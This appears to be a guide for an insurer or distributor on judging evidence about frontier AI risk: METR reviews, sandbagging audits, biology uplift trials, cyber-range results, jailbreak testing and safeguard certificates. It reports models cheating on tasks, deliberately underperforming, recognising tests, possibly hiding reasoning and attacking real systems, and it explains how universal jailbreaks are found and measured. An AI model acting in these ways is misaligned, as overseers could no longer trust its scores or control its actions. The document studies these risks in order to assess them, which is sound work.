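| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several of the long tasks |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given | The model didn't do the work the task was meant to measure |

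For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice had made little difference. The result was 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its competitors and couldn't fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR relied more on the developer's evidence.

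As with refusals, how to count cheating depends on what the score is for. In a test of useful work, cheating should count as failure. But an insurer worried about hacking should be slower to dismiss it, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test environment has shown some of the skill an attacker needs. The insurer should ask for the score under each counting rule and for a sample of the disputed runs.

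METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved the report. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Before relying on such a report, the firm should ask the evaluator whether the developer could have blocked it.

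### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, or what behaviour would earn a reward, in 48% of test runs. In 14%, it specifically identified the run as a test of honesty, ethics or similar behaviour.

It is less clear whether this awareness changed GPT-5's behaviour. At first, Apollo Research found that the model took covert actions less often when its reasoning mentioned being tested, which suggested that it was behaving well because of the test. A second analysis with better grading gave a different explanation: the test scenarios differed both in how often they produced awareness and in how often they produced covert actions. Within most scenarios, there was no significant link between the two. Apollo Research no longer considers the correlation clear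 evidence that awareness made GPT-5 more honest, but it can't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use.

A model that mentions less often that it is being tested may be less aware of it, or its awareness may have become harder to see, as Apollo Research noted in remarks on GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Forkast. METR drew some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since monitoring that catches obvious cheating would probably catch worse behavior too. METR would worry more about a successor with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

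In a capability test, a model's awareness that it is being tested matters mainly because it makes sandbagging possible. A model that recognises a hacking test could deliberately fail tasks it is able to solve, though it still can't solve tasks beyond its ability. Apollo Research reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in contrived scenarios where a good result would have led to the removal of its capabilities.

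*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic to find out whether testers would notice models underperforming. One team prepared five models for the final game. Two underperformed on some tests. The other three performed as well as they could, though some had harmless quirks that could look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of work, or about 20 business days for one person, to find out which models were underperforming. It could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and use probes, which search a model's activations for signs of deception.

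The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the one model it was confident in recommending for release was a sandbagger. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts, but they also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them. In a second round, the team got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

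Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. In a later analysis, training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on answers from other tests did not restore it. Training also sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so an increase didn't prove sandbagging.

An intermediary can accept that ambiguity more easily than a researcher can. If a model scores 30% on a hacking test and 65% after training on one correct answer, the firm should assume that a determined user could get 65%, whether the model was sandbagging or had misunderstood the format. So it is worth asking the developer or evaluator for scores after this kind of training. The evaluator needs at least one correct answer, which may not exist for a task nobody has solved, and permission to fine-tune the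 model. The researchers also warn that they built the underperformance into the model directly, and that sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning may be harder to remove.

### Biology tests with and without people

Even when a model does well on a biology test, the result can be hard to interpret. To cause harm with a model's answers to hard questions about viruses, someone would still have to understand them, notice the mistakes and do the laboratory work. In a hacking test, by contrast, a model that breaks into the test network has performed the harmful act itself.

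Leading models already outperform experts on several sets of biology questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much this helps beginners. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

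Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often gave incorrect details for another task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

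The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology questions don't translate directly into laboratory success, but weaker evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An insurer should pay more attention to the upper end of that interval than to the headline result. The models tested are also now well over a year old, and the participants were beginners, so the trial doesn't show how much a trained biologist might gain.

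Some studies fall between a question set and a laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on computer-based work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written and multiple-choice tests, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Such studies can measure whether people get useful answers from a model, but not whether they can put those answers into practice in a laboratory.

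A distributor can't commission an eight-week laboratory trial, but it can ask whether the developer has run or joined one, which model the participants used, whether the safeguards were off, and how large a benefit from the model the results fail to rule out. A poor score on well-designed questions would also be useful, because a model that can't answer them even with good elicitation is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory.

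### How quickly a clean result expires

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder one, called Zero Energy, with a security company's help. It had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the costs:

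| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to last much longer. If the Rotterdam firm had agreed in June to resell GPT-5.6 Sol, a clean result on Zero Energy would have been accurate for that model, but by the end of November it would have been badly wrong for the developer's newest model.

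The test conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The models' cyber safeguards were off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and that one Windows protection was switched off. Unlike most real networks, this one was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. But AISI thinks the models could have done better with better software around them, a larger budget or human guidance. The test therefore shows that the models could break into this network, but not how often they would succeed against the firm's customers.

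The gap between the models had been hard to predict from shorter tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network attack exercises and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 85% and 100%. Such differences can become much larger in a long attack, where one failed step may end the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would complete all 20 steps of an attack only 4% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would complete them 82% of the time. Real attackers can retry failed steps, but a firm that saw only the scores for short exercises could still easily underestimate how much the models differed.

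Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI used different targets and conditions, so its results don't show that this finding was wrong. But an intermediary that read only Irregular's report might have concluded that well-defended networks were safe from this model.

A finding can also go out of date while the product name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's easier network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier one. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference. But the newer checkpoint also completed three of ten attempts at an industrial control system test that no model had passed before. The firm should state the checkpoint and date in any finding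 about dangerous capabilities, and ask for new tests when the developer changes the model.

OpenAI takes a capability seriously before it has proof that the capability exists. Its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk covers models that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", but Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level. The Rotterdam firm could use the same standard and set its price and terms as if the model had any dangerous capability that good elicitation on the current version hasn't ruled out.

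## Checking safeguards against misuse and theft

If the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the Rotterdam firm depends on the developer's safeguards. Large developers usually combine several layers:

- **Trained refusals:** the developer trains the model to turn down harmful requests.
- **Input and output filters:** separate AI models, called classifiers, read requests and answers and block harmful ones.
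- **Account checks:** the developer finds out who a customer is before granting access.
- **Usage monitoring:** software and staff search past use for signs of misuse, and close accounts.
- **Protection of the weights:** security controls stop outsiders and employees from copying the model.

A developer can claim that a safeguard exists, that it is switched on for every customer, or that it works against someone determined to get around it. A filter may exist but be off for some customers, or be on for everyone but fail against anyone who spends an afternoon trying to bypass it. A third party can usually verify only the first claim from documents.

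| Layer | Does it exist? (documents) | Is it on for every customer? (inspection) | Does it work? (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Description of the safety training | Whether every version on sale had that training | Experts seek harmful answers with the filters off |
| Filters | List of what the filters should block | Live settings, exempt accounts, filter logs | Experts seek harmful answers with the filters on |
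| Account checks | Vetting policy | A sample of customer files | A tester applies with a false identity, with the developer's consent |
| Usage monitoring | Monitoring policy | Share of traffic that the monitoring covers | A tester misuses an account in an agreed way and times the response |
| Protection of the weights | Security policy and certificates | Access lists and copying logs | Hired attackers try to reach the weights |

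The documents should also list what each layer isn't meant to stop. Anthropic has published such a list, covering cyber uses, for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. If a customer suffers a loss from a use the filter was never meant to block, the firm may still face a claim even though the filter worked as designed.

### Whether the safeguards are switched on

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for about 50,000 contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, but a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging on the contractors' platforms until April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of these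 vendors could not have screened out even people seeking known types of chemical or biological weapon. Filters, monitoring and account checks had therefore all failed for the same people, so an insurer shouldn't assume that these safeguards fail independently.

Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind existed.

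These people were contractors, not a distributor's customers, but the case shows that a document can establish little about live settings. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 listed real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls among its safeguards while the gap was still open. The report did not cover the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

An inspector who sampled the filter logs would have missed the gap too, because the affected traffic wasn't in them. A better check is to compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the filters examined, using counts from separate systems. With 133 million exchanges missing from the filter count, the difference should have been obvious. The Rotterdam firm could ask for both totals every month for each product it resells.

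Anthropic deliberately exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions after manually vetting their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. A vaccine laboratory might well need such an exemption. The firm accepting liability should ask how many exempt accounts exist, who approves them and whether any belong to its own customers.

The developer could set its filters to block an agreed nonsense phrase, much as antivirus makers use a harmless test file that every product should flag. The firm could then send that phrase from each type of account it sells after every update. A block would show that the filter is connected, but not how well it recognises a real attack.

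If customers reach the model through the firm's own account, the developer may see only one customer, the firm. The firm then has to check its customers' identities itself, and may also have to do some of the monitoring.

Developers sometimes publish cases of misuse they have caught through monitoring. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, hacking and biological misuse. The report is good evidence that Anthropic monitors for misuse and acts on what it finds. It can't show what share of misuse the company catches, because nobody knows how many cases were missed.

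### The UK AI Security Institute's principles

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer that wants to show its safeguards are good enough:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.
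3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements.

The first step is especially useful to an intermediary, since nobody can pass or fail a test without a requirement. Many developers have a usage policy that forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks. AISI suggests turning such a rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent customers from doing so. The Rotterdam firm could ask for something more exact that an evaluator could test, such as "a person without hacking experience who spends 40 hours trying will not get a working attack on a company network".

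Who does the testing matters a good deal in the third step. AISI seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks in Anthropic's models than Anthropic's other channels are, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If a developer's own testers or its public bounty programme found nothing, the firm accepting liability should ask whether a stronger team has tried.

The principles don't cover theft of the model, which needs separate evidence.

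### How long an expert needs to get through

AISI's testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works for many harmful requests, and record how long they need to find it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one for every system they have tested, but the time varies widely. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, using a method that was already public. Jailbreaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new method.

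The result also depends on what the attacker wants. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests (Davies, 2025). Developers have put most of their effort into preventing a few catastrophic risks. A distributor is much more likely to face claims over fraud or harassment, so the firm should ask for separate results on those.

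Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the tester's skill and on which attacks the tester already knows, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. Results also depend on the scoring rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters of the kind Anthropic uses, describes a test in which people try to find one method that works on eight harmful questions. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. An answer that earned 45% would count as a failure, though it might still be useful to an attacker. The testers also report their own hours.

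In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models on weapons and cyberattack requests, using combinations of known jailbreak methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
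|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adjust the attack in response to the model's answers, which a determined person would certainly use, so the zeros are consistent with AISI's finding that it could break every system it had tested. They call their standard a minimum. The firm can reasonably treat a failure as a reason to refuse the model or restrict its use, but a pass doesn't show that the safeguards will hold against an expert.

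Tests with known jailbreaks are even weaker evidence that safeguards work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version avoided unsafe answers between 99.5% and 99.9% of the time on known jailbreaks, depending on the category. Developers patch attacks that circulate widely, so such a score is little evidence that a model will resist attacks they haven't seen.

A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily better protected. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a security company, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Timm and colleagues found 10 expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. But the newer model did no better in the other four areas, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall.

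### Turning hours into an estimate of harm

An insurer needs to put a monetary value on safeguards that resist testers for seven hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI wrote with several collaborators, proposes estimating the harm that would happen without the model and the harm that would happen with the model and its safeguards, then taking the difference. The second estimate uses the time testers spent, because some people will give up if misuse takes too long.

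Suppose safeguards raise the time it takes to use the model for a certain kind of fraud from ten minutes to seven hours, and the number of people who do so falls from 200 a year to 10. If each fraud costs its victims €50,000, the safeguards reduce the yearly loss from €10 million to €500,000. If four of the 10 remaining frauds would have happened without the model, they account for €200,000 of that loss, and the model adds the other €300,000.

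The testers can measure the seven hours reasonably well, but the number of people who would persist is mostly a guess. The insurer should check how the result changes if 50 people persist instead of 10. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so a developer may have to test them separately and combine the results. Given the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the insurer should ask how the calculation treats safeguards that fail together.

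### What 3,000 failed attacks can prove

Some developers report how many attacks failed instead of how long a successful one took. Suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and none succeeds. As with the random samples of training documents, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, or about 0.1% per attempt here.

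A popular model may face a million misuse attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 would succeed. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these rates.

The same arithmetic applies to the zeros in FAR.AI's random search. If its 1,000 combinations were a simple random sample, up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks.

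The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If 30 people each made 100 attempts that were mostly small variations on one idea, the evaluator has tested closer to 30 ideas than 3,000. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the upper bound is about 10%.

You can't predict from even a perfectly independent test what will happen once attackers learn from each other. The calculated bound holds only if future attempts resemble the tested ones, but if someone posts a universal jailbreak, others can copy it within minutes. If 1% of the next million attempts use a posted jailbreak that works 75% of the time, 7,500 will succeed, more than seven times the 1,000 that the bound seemed to allow. Making 30,000 attempts before launch instead of 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.01%, but the posted jailbreak would still succeed 7,500 times.

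Sharing methods undermines estimates based on hours for the same reason. In the fraud example, once one of the 10 persistent people publishes a method, the other 190 need only minutes again, and the yearly loss could return to €10 million. The claims would also tend to arrive together, and insurers have been unwilling to cover that kind of accumulation.

How quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks therefore matters about as much as the test results before launch. AISI's example safety case relies on measuring risk continuously while the model is in use, for example through repeated testing or a bounty for new jailbreaks, so that the developer can respond when attacks become easier. The Rotterdam firm should ask for a list of past jailbreaks showing when the developer learned of each one, when it fixed it, and whether the testers then tried variations.

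### What security certificates say about theft

For protection of the weights, the developer will probably offer certificates. Three are common, and an intermediary can easily read too much into them.

| Certificate or report | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a system for identifying security risks, choosing controls and correcting failures | Whether the controls would stop a particular attacker; anything outside the stated scope |
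| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a similar system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and impact assessments | Whether any particular model or filter works well |
| SOC 2 | An accountant's opinion on the company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Systems outside the company's description; often the controls at its suppliers |

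None of the three requires anyone to attempt a jailbreak or to steal the weights. The two ISO certificates concern how a company manages its risks, and a company can follow a sound process and still have a weak filter. An ISO 27001 certificate might also cover the developer's customer support systems but not the computers that store the weights, in which case it is no evidence that the weights are protected against theft. The firm should therefore ask for each certificate's scope and "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company uses and explains why it left others out.

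A SOC 2 report can be more informative, depending on its type. For a Type 1 report, the accountant examines the design of the company's controls as of one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists any failures, called exceptions. If the developer's description included a control such as "the filter examines all customer traffic", a Type 2 report could provide evidence that the filter had been switched on. The firm should ask for the full report, look for that control and read the exceptions.

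To assess protection against theft, the firm needs to know which attackers the developer has prepared for. Anthropic's security for its weights still followed its ASL-3 standard in August 2026, and thezvi criticised it for leaving attacks by nation-states out of scope. An insurer could accept this limit and exclude losses from state-sponsored theft. It could also ask for the results of a recent exercise in which hired attackers tried to reach the weights, once from outside the company and once with an ordinary employee's access.

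A developer can cut off stolen access to a model more easily than it can stop someone from using stolen weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for its models. The Next Web reports that this route had been open for several weeks, and that it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two of those weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

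### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so safeguards against weight theft don't apply to those models. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. According to AISI's trends report, basic techniques can also remove the trained refusals cheaply, and the developer can't patch a weakness in copies it doesn't host.

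Suppose the Rotterdam firm resells a hosted version of a model that is also free to download. The firm can learn something about what its own customers can do by testing the hosted filters, but almost nothing about what a criminal could do with a copy on a rented server. The relevant evidence for those copies comes from capability tests with the safeguards off.

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and this safeguard does remain in a downloaded copy. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for protein models, which biologists use to predict or design proteins, and left useful abilities intact. But it was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", so someone with the right data might train the missing knowledge back in. A test of this safeguard should include an attempt to do that.

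Closed models can have a milder version of the same problem. AISI warns that letting customers fine-tune a model may introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. If the firm sells fine-tuning, it should have the safeguards tested on a fine-tuned version as well as the standard one. If it sells weights for customers to run on their own servers, those customers must supply the filters, and the firm should check that they have.

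### When a developer says its filters aren't good enough

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He said the pause had delayed some launches.

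Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that one reason was to "improve the security guarding its model weights". Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay, and it didn't affect the models already on sale.

An intermediary should give the statement about the classifiers more weight than an ordinary assurance, because Anthropic was admitting a weakness and giving up sales. But Amodei was comparing the classifiers with what more capable models need, not calling them inadequate for the models customers already had. A filter that lets through one harmful request in 1,000 may be acceptable for a model that writes clumsy scam emails but far too weak for one that can break into company networks.

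A distributor of Anthropic's current models could ask whether those models use the same classifiers, what standard Anthropic applied, and how far short of it the classifiers fell. When Anthropic resumes general release, the distributor should ask for the test results from before and after the improvement and find out whether the standard changed.

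## Reviewing the developer's own risk assessment

Developers use their newest models internally, often before releasing them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model in August 2026 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. If such a model planted a backdoor in its successor, the Rotterdam firm could receive the backdoor in an update and test the product for weeks without finding it. An insurer that covers the developer itself has more at stake, because it may have to pay if an internal model breaks into somebody else's computers, as has already happened.

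The developer's own risk assessment is usually the fullest account of these risks. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months with some passages removed, and METR has reviewed several using non-public material. The assessments cover catastrophic risks, so a favourable review isn't evidence that the model won't defame someone.

### How a reviewer works through the argument

A reviewer starts by identifying the claims that support the conclusion. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument that misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) poses a low risk rests on eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for this: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained these models,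 and an "alignment assessment" that looks for bad behaviour. The reviewer can then ask how well the other three reasons would support the claim if, say, the alignment assessment turned out to be worthless.

For each claim, METR asks whether Anthropic has explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It grades any problem as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't invalidate the main conclusion, and only a critical one would make METR reject that conclusion. METR can find several significant problems and still agree overall, so the Rotterdam firm should read the list of problems as well as the verdict.

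The reviewer also needs to record how it knows each fact, whether from seeing the data, interviewing an employee, or relying on the developer's representation. Interviews are most useful with employees who haven't seen the company's official answers. Finally, the reviewer compares the full text with the public version and states whether any conclusion depends on what the developer removed.

### The 2025 pilot

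*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or running copies of itself without permission.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team spent about ten weeks examining the risk report's argument. The team read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic also completed a checklist similar to the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5.

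METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine routes. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that a model would have to write down any strategy for deceiving its developer, so someone would probably notice. METR thought a model might learn to conceal bad behaviour, or to recognise a test, without writing anything about it. It also criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

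Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems to have given its first answer without looking closely enough, which is a risk with any representation, but nothing suggests that it was lying.

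Other answers got less scrutiny. METR had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist responses, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat. METR had completed one interview by the time of publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although this estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in capability.

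The published review lists three significant and nine minor problems, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Much of the difference came from Anthropic correcting its report or answering METR's questions. METR found the redactions small and reasonable. Of the redacted information, it considered only the compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 to be important to its assessment. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers in the public version that it had given METR this information. Readers without access to it could at least see which conclusions depended on it.

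### Claude Opus 4.6

The next review followed the same pattern, but METR was less comfortable with Anthropic's argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave well in them. METR also had examples of misbehaviour, such as 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though METR hadn't checked the two models in identical ways. METR reasoned that if Opus 4.6 did such things,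 it might also have faults that nobody had found.

METR's other main objection was to a survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work by itself. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR traced this figure to an earlier document, which showed that three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have pressured them. An intermediary that read only "0 of 16" would not have known that any answers had changed.

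Anthropic also told METR privately that a test of covert sabotage had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

After seeing METR's draft, Anthropic revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant and six minor criticisms. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor a larger share of its internal AI use. METR published reviews of both versions and advises readers to use the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. The Rotterdam firm should ask for both versions of any report like this. It can judge the argument from the revised version, but the original is better evidence of how careful the developer is before an outsider checks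 its work.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a separate document, Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026, covering the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

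### Why METR could agree with a report it found inadequate

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had attacked real systems.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of that report, and METR called the review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence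 suggested.

These judgements are compatible because METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that the developer's tests would detect such goals 30% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls only to about 3.6%. If a model with such goals would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is about 0.04%, which the reviewer might call low even though the tests did very little to reduce it.

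If a more capable successor gets the same test results but would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises 25-fold, to about 0.9%. An intermediary that relies on such a review should therefore treat it as out of date once the developer releases a substantially more capable model. An insurer writing a twelve-month policy should ask what evidence of safety would remain if the model's limitations disappeared halfway through the year.

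How quickly that happens depends partly on how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

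The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

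The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also gave different impressions of this speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that was still below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It said the true figure could plausibly be higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

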